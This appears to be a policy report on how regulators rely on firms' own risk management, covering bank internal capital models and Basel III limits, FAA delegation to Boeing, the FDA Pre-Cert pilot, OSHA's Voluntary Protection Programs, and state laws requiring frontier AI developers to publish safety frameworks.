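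These exercises isolate the effect of the method, since every bank is assessing the same exposures. But governments and large companies default too rarely for later results to show which bank is right. Banks also knew that supervisors would read these answers, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The same July study partly supports banks that object to comparisons of their average risk weights. The committee examined more than 100 banks and attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in those averages to differences in the assets the banks held. For example, a bank that lends mostly on houses should have a lower average than one that lends mostly to small businesses. The rest of the variation reflected differences in banks' methods and in national rules, and only some of it could come from banks understating their risk.

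### Before and after approval

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014), in *The manipulation of basel risk-weights*, studied 115 banks in 21 countries, all of which eventually received regulators' approval to use their own models under the IRB approach. They found that the banks' risk-weighted assets fell as a share of total assets after approval.

Some fall was expected, because regulators had deliberately set the IRB formula to give slightly lower requirements, as compensation for the cost of adopting it. In the German data the intended saving was small. Loans still under the standard rule had an average risk weight of 61.6%, and the IRB formula would have given 59.0% for the same loans with the same PDs. The fall could also have come from banks moving into safer assets, or measuring their risk better than the standard rule did. Mariathasan and Merrouche allowed for the mix of assets and still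 found a fall, and they argue that neither modelling choices nor better measurement can fully explain it. The fall was particularly large at weakly capitalised banks, which had the most use for a lower requirement.

This evidence covers more countries than the German study but is weaker on each bank. A bank's total for "corporate loans" does not show whether the bank has shifted its lending from risky companies to safe ones. Mariathasan and Merrouche also did not compare banks' estimates with later defaults loan by loan, so they had to infer manipulation partly by ruling out other explanations.

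Earlier work by Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012), in a version that covered the crisis of 2007 to 2010, contains a result in favour of internal models. For banks under Basel II, the capital ratio based on risk weights predicted bank failures better than simple leverage when the risk of a crisis was low, but worse when it was high. For banks outside Basel II, the two measures did about equally well in both conditions. So the weights contained useful information, though less of it when a crisis was likely.

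### Trading losses

The earliest well-known study of banks' value-at-risk (VaR) models found them too cautious. In *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (2002), Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien compared the daily trading results of six large American banks with the banks' VaR estimates from 1998 to early 2000. On average, losses exceeded the estimates on fewer than 1% of days.

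That is evidence against the view that banks always understate risk to save capital. A bank may prefer a high estimate because exceptions are embarrassing and can raise its multiplier. However, part of the apparent caution may come from banks counting fees and dealers' margins as trading results, as they also did in the precommitment trial.

The estimates were also less accurate than the low number of exceptions suggests. The exceptions clustered in the turmoil of late 1998, and some losses far exceeded VaR. Berkowitz and O'Brien found that a simple statistical forecast based only on a bank's recent profits and losses did at least as well as the bank's elaborate model, because it adjusted faster when volatility changed. Capital requirements based on a bank's model can therefore be too high in most months and too low in the worst one.

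Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether a bank's risk estimates get worse when it has more to gain from a low estimate. They studied banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. Banks had substantially more exceptions in the quarter after their shareholders' capital fell. In their first draft (2014), they reported three times as many exceptions after a one-standard-deviation fall in capital.

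They split the gap between actual and reported risk into two parts, as their presentation of the study sets out:

actual risk − reported risk = (risk at realised volatility − risk at predicted volatility) + underreporting.

The expression in brackets is honest error, which arises when markets turn out more or less volatile than the model predicted. The last term depends on the bank's incentives. If capital did not affect reporting, it should not predict exceptions once the researcher has controlled for honest error.

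A bank's motive to underreport risk and honest errors in its risk model tend to arise together. A trading bank often loses capital because markets have become volatile, and the same volatility is likely to make its model fail. Underreporting was especially frequent when the whole financial system was under strain, which is when even a model built in good faith would be least reliable. To help separate motive from error, Begley and colleagues used a point in the Basel rules where the expected gain from underreporting jumps. There is no reason for honest errors to jump at the same point, so a change in reporting there is better evidence of a motive. They could not observe decisions inside any particular bank, so their result describes only what banks tended to do. Sizova also found underreporting in a larger, hand-collected dataset.

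A bank can report less risk without falsifying anything by choosing less conservative methods, and a supervisor who checked only its arithmetic would find no error. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that the choices left to banks, such as how to simulate losses and how much price history to use, led to systematic differences in reported risk, and that banks with little capital tended to choose the less conservative methods.

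### Did stricter supervision improve the estimates?

In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) began supervising the euro area's largest banks, generally those with assets of more than €30 billion. National authorities continued to supervise the smaller ones, and the rules stayed the same for both. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, used this change to test whether the supervisor makes a difference. They looked at German companies that borrowed from both a bank that moved to the ECB and one that did not, so that changes in the companies' own fortunes would not affect the comparison.

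Before the change, the larger banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than the smaller banks did for the same company, even though their loss rates on these loans were 0.6 percentage points higher. Afterwards, the larger banks' risk weights rose by about seven percentage points relative to the smaller banks', and the gap disappeared. Their probabilities of default for the same borrowers rose by 4.1% relative to the smaller banks'. Losses did not change, so the loans had not become riskier.

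This is good evidence that a supervisor can correct low estimates without abolishing internal models. It also suggests that the German authorities had been too lenient with large banks. Among banks of similar size, those whose new supervisory teams included a smaller share of officials from the home country reported higher risk. Behn and colleagues found that larger banks reported higher probabilities of default, which seems inconsistent with leniency toward large banks. But risk weights also depend on estimates of losses after default, and the two studies compared different groups of banks.

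The estimates improved in some respects, but for less risky loans the larger banks' models became worse at distinguishing borrowers who later defaulted from those who did not. The spread of PDs at these banks also narrowed by 6% relative to the smaller banks. Haselmann and colleagues think the ECB was less biased than the national authorities but knew less about the banks. A supervisor who pushes every estimate upwards can correct the average but lose some of the detail that internal models were meant to provide.

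The larger banks also cut their lending to the same company by about 10% more than the smaller banks did, and the cuts were deepest for risky companies. Some of that lending moved to smaller banks, which are easier to wind up if they fail but may have weaker risk management. Haselmann and colleagues could not say whether the financial system was safer as a result.

Since then, officials have gained a way to look at many models at once. The consultancy ADVISORI reports in *PD Model Backtesting in the Spotlight* that a 2026 paper from the European Banking Authority compared reported PDs with actual default rates, grade by grade, at banks across the EU that use the IRB approach. The authority was already collecting the necessary data.

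## How have financial regulators limited reliance on firms' own models since 2008?

After the 2008 crisis, regulators abolished internal models for a few kinds of risk. For most lending and trading, they kept the models but limited how far a bank's own estimates could lower its capital requirement. Most of these limits come from Basel III, which the Basel Committee issued in two main parts, in 2010 and 2017. *Finalising Basel III* (2017) still says that internal models should measure risk more accurately than the standard rules do. But it also acknowledges that banks have a reason to minimise the risk weights that determine their capital, and that nobody can reliably model some assets, such as loans to borrowers who rarely default.

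### The leverage ratio

Under the leverage ratio, a bank's Tier 1 capital must equal at least 3% of its total exposures, regardless of its own risk estimates. Northern Rock had £101 billion of assets at the end of 2006, so a 3% ratio would have required about £3 billion of Tier 1 capital. In summer 2007, using its own model helped the bank cut its risk-based requirement to £1.5 billion.

The leverage ratio guards against risk weights that are too low for any reason, whether the bank deliberately underestimated its risks or the formula left something out. But a bank constrained only by this ratio could earn more by swapping a government bond for a risky loan, without needing more capital. The committee therefore uses it as a backstop to the risk-based rule, which requires Tier 1 capital of at least 6% of risk-weighted assets. Leaving aside the extra buffers banks must hold, the leverage ratio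 is stricter only when a bank's average risk weight is below 50%. The largest international banks must meet a higher minimum leverage ratio, such as 4% for a bank whose risk-based buffer is 2%.

Basel III has separate liquidity rules for the kind of funding loss that brought down Northern Rock. One of them requires a bank to hold enough liquid assets to last through 30 days of stress.

### Limits on default and loss estimates

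Basel III also limits the estimates that a bank may use under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* sets the minimum probability of default at 0.05%, except for governments. A bank that makes its own estimates of loss given default must use at least 25% for an unsecured loan to a company, and at least 10% if property fully secures the loan. A bank that expected to lose only 10% on an unsecured loan would therefore need two and a half times as much capital as its own estimate implied.

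The minimum PD is too low to correct most of the underreporting that Behn and colleagues found in Germany. For the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs, banks reported an average of 0.06%, which is above the minimum, so they could still use it. With the 45% LGD and 2.5-year maturity of the earlier example, a PD of 0.06% gives a risk weight of about 22%, whereas the actual default rate of 0.53% would give about 71%.

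The Basel Committee also limited what a bank may estimate. For loans to financial institutions, and to companies in groups with revenues above €500 million, a bank can still estimate the probability of default but must use the loss given default set by the rules. It can't use the internal ratings-based approach for shares.

### The output floor

The output floor limits how much a bank's models can reduce its capital requirement. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with its models and again under the standard rules, and it must use at least 72.5% of the standard figure. If the standard rules give €100 billion and the models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At the 8% minimum, it needs €5.8 billion of capital, compared with €4.8 billion under its models and €8 billion under the standard rules. If the bank lowered its estimates until the models gave €50 billion, it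 would still need €5.8 billion.

Because the floor applies to the bank's total, it may not limit a very low estimate for one type of loan. In a worked example in the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, a bank's models give a total of 76 and the standard rules give 140, so the floor raises the bank's figure to 101.5. But another bank might have two portfolios, each with €50 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard rules. If it models only one of them, and the model halves that portfolio's figure, its total is €75 billion. This is above the €72.5 billion floor, so the bank keeps the whole reduction.

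Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed* calls the output floor perhaps the most contentious part of Basel III and reports that disagreement over its level delayed the reforms by a year. Under the international timetable published by the BIS, the floor starts at 50% in 2023 and rises in steps to 72.5% in 2028. *Basel III reforms expected to lift large bank capital requirements by 2.1%* reports a Basel Committee estimate, based on data from the end of 2024, that the final reforms as a whole would raise minimum capital at 84 large international banks by an average of 2.1%.

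### Operational risk

Operational risk is the risk of losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. These losses include fines for misconduct, which rose sharply after 2008. Banks could previously use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed for operational risk. The Basel Committee found that some banks' capital had not covered their losses, and that fines and control failures are hard to predict with a model.

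The Basel Committee replaced banks' own models of operational risk with a single formula. It sets a bank's capital requirement by multiplying a measure of the bank's income by a factor based on its losses over the previous ten years. The bank's own forecasts of its losses no longer affect the requirement. The formula can be slow to respond when a bank's controls deteriorate, because years may pass before a large loss raises the requirement.

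### Stress tests that supervisors design

A bank that designs its own stress tests can leave out the scenario that matters most, as Northern Rock did. Having the supervisor choose the scenario prevents this and lets officials compare how different banks fare.

The general provisions of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* require banks that use trading models to test their portfolios against supervisors' scenarios as well as their own. Supervisors can, for example, have a bank test its current portfolio against the stock market crash of 1987 or the subprime crisis. They can also have it assume that prices that normally move independently all move together, as they did for days at a time in past crises. The Federal Reserve goes further by using its own models to project large banks' losses in its stress tests.

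These tests address the problem of banks choosing convenient scenarios, but officials can also fail to anticipate the next crisis. If all banks prepare for the same official scenario, they may all neglect the same danger.

### Tests for each trading desk

A bank's trading model can look accurate overall and still be badly wrong about one business. Under the Basel Committee's new trading rules, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), supervisors approve models desk by desk and can withdraw approval from a single desk. A bank cannot keep a desk on the standard rule just because that gives a lower capital requirement.

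The rules also make expected shortfall the models' main measure. This is the average of the losses beyond a cutoff like the one VaR marks, and banks calculate it for a year of market stress. Before UBS's losses in 2007, its VaR model didn't average the losses beyond the cutoff or use a year of market stress.

Each desk must pass backtesting. The testing chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* moves a desk to the standard rule if its losses exceed its model's 99% estimate on more than 12 days in a year, or its 97.5% estimate on more than 30. These limits are generous, since an accurate model would average two or three such days at 99% and about six at 97.5%. A desk whose losses exceeded its 99% estimate on 5% of days, five times too often, would still have about an even chance of staying within the limit of 12, assuming the days were independent.

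A profit-and-loss attribution test checks whether the risk model leaves out something that affects the desk's results. Each day the bank calculates how much the previous evening's positions gained or lost at the new prices, once with the pricing systems behind its reported profits and once with the risk model. Over 250 days, the two sets of results should rise and fall together, with a rank correlation above 0.80. They should also have a similar spread, with a maximum gap below 0.09 between their cumulative distributions. If the correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12, the desk must use the standard rule until it passes.

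JPMorgan's model might well have passed the attribution test despite the spreadsheet mistake, because the mistake affected the estimate of volatility and not necessarily the prices of the positions. Counting exceptions for that office alone would have been more likely to expose it.

The test can also reject a good model. Panayiotis Dionysopoulos of ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, complained in Markets Media that regulators had not properly tested the original version and that it could reject sound models. The Basel Committee later redesigned the test to separate good models from poor ones more reliably.

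### The European Central Bank's review

These safeguards limit what a bank gains from a bad model, but supervisors still have to identify the bad ones. The European Central Bank (ECB) began a review of banks' models in 2016 and carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. According to the ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models*, 161 of these covered lending, 31 covered trading and eight covered the risk that the other party to a contract such as a derivative defaults.

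The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them severe, in models that supervisors had already approved. Estimates of loss given default were the weakest. In models for households and small businesses, inspectors found at least one severe problem with these estimates in 95% of the investigations that reviewed them. The figure for probabilities of default was 67%.

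The ECB estimated that its restrictions, together with the model changes it approved, would raise risk-weighted assets under the investigated models by 12%, or about €275 billion. The ECB (2021) attributed the rise to banks that "held more risks than they previously estimated". Most of the increase came from lending. *Risk.net* reported in *ECB's Trim found 900 flaws with 31 banks' market risk models* that fixing the trading models added only €11 billion.

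The ECB acknowledged that some of the 5,800 findings arose because countries had interpreted the same requirements differently or because earlier guidance was unclear, so not all of them show banks gaming the rules. Most investigations of household and small-business models found no severe fault in how banks calculated past default rates. The 12% measures what banks needed after officials had corrected the models, not how much they later lost. The ECB chose the most important lending models, so the figure may not hold for the rest.

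The ECB concluded that banks could keep their models if they corrected the flaws. It issued or prepared 253 decisions, 74% of which restricted a model's use or adjusted its results. It also found that it often had to ask for better documentation, analysis and justification where the rules let banks design their own methods, and was more likely to tell a bank to change its calculation where the rules were specific. This suggests that supervisors find it harder to prove a model wrong when the bank has more freedom to design it.

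### The banks' objections

Banks argue that the output floor penalises safe lending. Suppose a mortgage has a standard risk weight of 35% and the bank's model gives it 15%. If the floor determines the bank's total risk-weighted assets, each extra mortgage counts at 72.5% of the standard weight, or about 25%. A risky business loan with a standard weight of 100% counts at 72.5%, even if the model gives it 150%. The floor therefore raises the capital requirement for the safe loan and lowers it for the risky one, the kind of distortion that internal models were supposed to correct.

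This objection holds if the model is right about which loan is safe. The argument for the floor is that the model may be wrong, as Northern Rock's 15% probably was. The distortion is also limited, because a bank that keeps adding risky loans eventually raises its models' total above the floor.

Banks also say that they have less reason to maintain good models if greater accuracy doesn't lower their capital requirements. ICMA's *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB)* summarises a mid-2019 ECB survey that gives this some support, as only about 40% of the banks using trading models intended to seek approval under the new rules. But a bank needs good estimates to price loans and limit its traders' losses, whether or not they lower its capital requirement. If it abandons a model once the capital savings shrink, the model may not have been much use for anything else.

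Finally, common rules may make banks more alike. If every bank faces the same risk weights, they may all buy the assets that the rules treat too leniently and then have to sell them in the same crisis. This is a drawback of relying on one formula, but separate models did not reliably prevent it either. UBS and Deutsche Bank used their own models, and both had far too many days in 2007 and 2008 when losses exceeded the models' estimates.

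### Where the rules stood in 2026

On 19 March 2026, the Federal Reserve and the other two US federal banking agencies proposed sharply limiting banks' use of internal models. According to the Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), a single "expanded risk-based approach" for the largest banks would replace the model-based "advanced approaches". Banks could no longer use internal models for credit or operational risk, but they could still use them for trading, under what the law firm Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) calls a "more restrictive hybrid approach".

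The agencies say they want to simplify the rules. According to Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules*, large American banks currently calculate their capital requirement under both the standard rules and their own models, and must meet the higher result. A lending model can therefore raise a bank's overall requirement but cannot lower it below the standard one, so removing the model would remove a second check without taking away any relief. The OCC (2026), one of the three agencies, said that the proposals would modestly reduce large banks' capital requirements. The proposals also omit the output floor for trading risk, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*, so trading models might lower a bank's requirement by more than Basel III allows.

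The Federal Reserve's governors approved the proposals by six votes to one, and the agencies took comments until 18 June. Mayer Brown expected a final rule later in 2026. The SEC's separate rule for broker-dealers still lets approved firms use their own models.

The United Kingdom is narrowing the use of models for lending while trying to make trading models more attractive. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has adopted final rules that HM Treasury says will apply from 1 January 2027. The PRA's policy includes the 72.5% output floor, and it also proposed minimum estimates and restrictions on models for shares and for borrowers who rarely default. The PRA says in *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026) that it delayed the start by a year because it did not know when other major jurisdictions would act and because it considered competitiveness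 and growth.

The new rules for trading models start a year later, on 1 January 2028. In June 2026 the PRA proposed to make them easier to meet, partly by allowing a longer monitoring period for the attribution test and relaxing the data requirements for assets that rarely trade. Pithia and Lagan say in *FRTB regulation* that the changes aim to encourage more banks to use trading models. Until 2028, according to PwC, banks may keep using the trading models they already have permission to use.

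The European Union has also narrowed the use of models for lending. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III market risk rules* says that all of Basel III except the trading rules has applied since January 2025. The Commission postponed the trading rules by two years, to January 2027, and in June 2026 it adopted three years of relief from their full effect. This relief covers both the standard rule and internal models, so it does not particularly favour models. The Commission justified the relief by saying that Britain's later start date for trading models and American plans that depart from the international standard could put EU banks at a disadvantage.

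Part of the relief is a multiplier to offset the higher requirements. *3rd FRTB DA Technical issues and Supervisory Benchmarking* (2026) explains that a bank can qualify only if its requirement on 31 March 2027 is higher under the new trading rules than under the old ones. Some banks may qualify because a new rule overstates their risk, but others may qualify because their old models understated it.

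## What happened when aviation, medical software and workplace regulators tried it?

Outside finance, relief usually means lighter checking by officials. US regulators of aircraft, medical software and workplaces have each offered this to firms that could show they had good processes, although the medical software scheme never got beyond the pilot stage.

### Aircraft

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021), a new airliner needs three kinds of approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA): a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for manufacturing, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. Under the standard rule, FAA staff check that the manufacturer has complied. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA can instead approve a unit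 inside the company to do much of this checking on its behalf. The company must have qualified staff and a procedures manual that the FAA has approved. The company still has to meet the same safety standards, but it no longer has to wait for an official to confirm each step.

The FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself. *Insurance Journal's Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog (2021)* reports that the agency was still short of engineering resources after the 737 MAX crashes. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the FAA, also credits the agency with a historically excellent safety record. The FAA built much of that record while delegating work to manufacturers' employees. This shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, but not how safe it would have been without delegation. In 2018 Congress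 told the FAA to reduce delays, partly by making full use of its power to delegate.

Boeing's 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines, mounted in a different position, affected its stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS relied on only one. The FAA approved the design in March 2017.

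In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. In March 2019 the same kind of fault brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 six minutes after takeoff, killing 157. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later and kept it grounded for 20 months.

The inspector general's office found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA relied on manufacturers to flag significant changes, and Boeing had not flagged MCAS as one. The inspector general also found that Boeing's unit did not give its members enough independence. Dowling (2021) reports in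 *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* that the same Boeing engineer sometimes worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA.

The 2020 *Final Committee Report* by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was harsher. It blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its managers' lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration, which it said the industry had captured. The staff considered two crashes of a compliant aircraft model in less than five months clear evidence that the regulatory system was flawed.

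Delegation probably contributed to the failure, because it left people with divided loyalties to judge a design that Boeing was under great pressure to finish. But if FAA engineers had done all the checks themselves, they could also have missed the danger if Boeing had given them the same incomplete information. The FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old designs, whoever did the checking. The FAA also sometimes overruled its technical experts, according to Plane and Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. There were failures outside certification too. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had regained control of the same aircraft by switching off the power to its automatic tail controls, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log.

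Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The new law made it illegal to put undue pressure on members of a company's ODA unit or give them conflicting work, and repealed two of the 2018 provisions that had encouraged faster certification. It also required manufacturers to run an FAA-approved safety management system, a set of formal company-wide procedures for controlling risk. The law allowed larger penalties for pressuring unit members, because earlier penalties had been small compared with the value of aircraft orders. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports a $1.21 million settlement of two cases in which the FAA alleged, among other things, that Boeing had pressured unit members. Lion Air's 2011 order from Boeing was worth $22 billion.

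### Taking powers away from Boeing and giving them back

In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX. When the plane returned to service, FAA staff inspected each newly built one in person. In 2022 the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the certificates for the 787, because of production faults.

Direct checks had their own weaknesses. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, during the effort to reapprove the 737 MAX, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots would react to an MCAS failure. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX only a few months old. The FAA was issuing all the certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft at the time, so its final check had not prevented the accident. It then capped production of the 737 MAX, and raised the cap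 in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*).

By then the FAA had begun to restore Boeing's powers. In May 2025 it renewed the company's ODA for three years. From 29 September, Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Over eight months, the FAA found comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own. Boeing regained the power to issue certificates for all aircraft of both types on 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). The agency said this would let its inspectors spend more time looking for problems earlier in production.

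Alternating the weeks was a sensible test because Boeing and the FAA were certifying aircraft from the same production lines in the same period. It gives some evidence that Boeing could do this job as well as the FAA. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results and had a strong reason to be careful, and its staff may behave differently in a few years. The test also covered only finished aircraft, while the MCAS failure was in approving a design. The inspector general's office recommended that the FAA update the rule for adding new technology to existing designs, and it still lists that recommendation as open.

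### Medical software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often reviews a medical device before a company can sell it. Developers may want to update medical software frequently, and the FDA thought that a legal framework from 1976 was poorly suited to such products. In July 2017 it began a pilot of precertification, or Pre-Cert. A company that had shown "organizational excellence" would get a shorter review of each product and would monitor how its products performed after release.

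FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes how officials appraised companies, in person and remotely. They looked at 12 areas, including leadership, risk management, testing and the handling of outside suppliers, and talked to staff ranging from security engineers to customer service. They also collected about 250 measures that companies could use to track their own work, such as the number of complaints, software defects and releases they had to reverse.

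At the lowest level of maturity, a company could show that it followed its documented procedures. At a higher level, it could show particular occasions when it had improved a device because of what it found in its own data. The FDA found these examples more informative than the procedures alone.

The pilot had only nine participants. Federal law requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it collects the same information from ten or more parties, and the FDA stayed below that number. It could not compel the nine to supply anything extra, and what they volunteered was hard to standardize.

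The FDA tried to compare the new method with ordinary review in two ways. It went back to products it had already reviewed, and it tested whether a summary of an appraisal could replace some of the usual software documents. Reviewers could work with either a short statement that the company had passed or a detailed report. A medium-length summary raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves.

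For new products, officials prepared "mock" applications under the Pre-Cert method while the real ones went through De Novo review, the FDA's route for new types of device that pose low to moderate risk. The real decision depended only on the ordinary review, so the experiment exposed patients to no extra risk. But few suitable products were available, and the FDA concluded that this was not the best way to test the idea. Its final report gives no count of how often the two methods led to the same decision.

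The early appraisals also had no fixed criteria, because the FDA did not want to settle the design too soon. As a result, their findings were too vague to support decisions about products. The FDA concluded that an appraisal could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It also needed to do more work to identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

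The law was another obstacle, because any special conditions the FDA set for a participant's device under De Novo review would also apply to similar devices from companies outside the pilot. The agency ended the pilot in September 2022, saying that its approach was not practical under existing law and that a new approach would need legislation. It still thought appraisals could shorten individual reviews by covering matters common to all of a company's products.

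### Workplaces

OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs have exempted approved sites from routine inspections since 1982. *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, lists the conditions for approval. A site needs committed managers, involved workers, a thorough analysis of its hazards, controls to prevent them, and training. It must have had this system for at least a year, and its injury and illness rates must have been below the industry average for at least one of the last three years.

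Before OSHA approves a site, three to five of its staff usually spend about four days there, sometimes with help from volunteers who work at other approved sites. The reviewers interview workers and managers and are supposed to verify the injury rates. Some workers told GAO that the process had fixed problems they had been raising for years. Others worried that standards slipped after the reviewers left.

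OSHA officials thought the best evidence for the programme was that its members reported injury and illness rates about 50% below their industries' averages. But a site needs a low rate to join, so its low rate afterwards may have nothing to do with joining. Suppose that half the sites in an industry have two injuries a year for every 100 workers and the other half have six, for an average of four. If only the sites with two can join, the members' rate will be 50% below the average even if membership prevents no injuries. OSHA needed to compare members with similar sites outside the programme to measure its effect, but GAO found that OSHA had not done so.

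Some of the reported rates were also wrong. In GAO's representative sample, 35% of the sites with enough data had reported a different rate from the one OSHA staff recorded when they visited. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7. Some workers said that managers used the programme's requirements to press them not to report injuries. In almost 80% of cases, regional offices had not obtained the approval they needed to see medical records, so they could not verify the rates properly.

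GAO also examined what OSHA did after workers died. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 people died at 30 approved sites. Five of these sites left the programme voluntarily, OSHA put another five on one-year conditional status, and three were awaiting the results of investigations. The other 17 stayed in the programme until their next scheduled review. One site had three separate fatal accidents. Another kept the highest status, Star, after inspectors found seven serious violations connected with a death.

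A death does not prove that a site's safety system is poor, and these 30 sites were a small share of the more than 2,000 in the programme by 2008. More seriously, the files contained no record of staff reassessing the sites' safety systems after the deaths. OSHA was also slow to act on other warning signs. In 2007, 12% of sites had at least one three-year injury or illness rate above their industry's average, and one reported a rate of 10.0 when the average was 2.4.

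OSHA was trying to expand the programme at the same time. Headquarters gave regional offices yearly targets for new sites, and the number of sites more than doubled between 2003 and 2008. Some regions saved time by reviewing only one or two of the four parts of a site's safety system, although OSHA later stopped this. Several regional administrators doubted that they had the staff for further growth. The programme was supposed to free inspectors for more dangerous workplaces, but it was taking up much of their time.

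OSHA agreed with GAO's recommendations, but a later audit by the Labor Department's inspector general found similar problems. Safety+Health's *OSHA’s VPP controls are insufficient* reports that 13% of participants had stayed in the programme despite above-average injury rates or citations for breaking safety rules. OSHA's policy allowed sites with high injury rates to remain for up to six years. According to ISHN, 60% of the reported rates that auditors checked differed from the original records by more than half. The auditors used their judgement to choose which rates to check, so the figure may not hold for the whole programme. OSHA replied that it generally followed its procedures and that most sites had exemplary safety systems.

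### Did a good process predict a safe product or site?

The evidence from OSHA is the most extensive but the hardest to interpret. Approved sites reported fewer injuries, so OSHA's approval may well have identified safer workplaces. But anyone could have picked out the same sites from their past injury rates without looking at their safety systems. To isolate the value of a good system, a researcher would have to compare sites with similar past injury rates and see whether those with strong systems had fewer injuries later than those with weak ones.

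The FDA's pilot started from the premise that consistent, rigorous development produces safe and effective software. The agency found that companies used their indicators to improve their products, but it did not compare the later safety of products from companies with strong and weak appraisals. The nine companies that volunteered would have been too few for a convincing comparison, and companies confident in their processes were probably more likely to volunteer.

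In aviation, following the approved process did not ensure a safe design. The 737 MAX's fatal flaw was in MCAS, a feature specific to that aircraft, and a process that worked well for other parts of the aircraft could not make up for misjudging it. The FDA reached a similar view about software when it decided that many devices needed separate checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity. A company's process may therefore be a better guide to familiar products than to new ones, although two cases are not enough to establish this.

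Routine work is also much easier to check. Boeing finishes enough aircraft for the FAA to compare the weeks when it certifies them itself with the weeks when Boeing does, and a large factory has enough minor injuries for a bad year to stand out. By contrast, airlines had been carrying passengers on the 737 MAX for 17 months before the first crash exposed the flaw in its design.

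## Which AI rules give weight to a developer's own risk management?

A bank gained from an approved internal model because the standard rule would have required more capital. Developers of the most advanced AI models usually have no such stricter rule to escape. California's main law on these models requires the largest developers to write and follow a safety framework, but sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so the framework is itself the standard rule for those developers. In July 2026 the state still had no law requiring independent audits of AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

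A law that relies on developers to judge their own risks is therefore an exemption only if they would otherwise face stricter rules. Some provisions in the EU, Texas and Colorado meet this condition, but several of them depend on what an AI system does or how a violation was discovered, and very little on how well the developer manages risk.

### Safety frameworks as the standard rule

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), these developers must write, publish and follow a framework for their most advanced models. The framework must cover topics such as the developer's use of national and international standards, but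 the developer decides what to promise on each. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

This is the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, but without the step in which an agency approves the company's rules. A developer that promises to test for a danger every month can break the law by missing a month, but it could hardly break a promise to test when it thinks fit. The law also lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law may therefore give developers a reason to promise less, although they must do so publicly, and customers and journalists can compare their frameworks.

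New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, including a published framework and a report within 72 hours of a serious incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits add a check on the developer's self-assessment without lowering any requirement.

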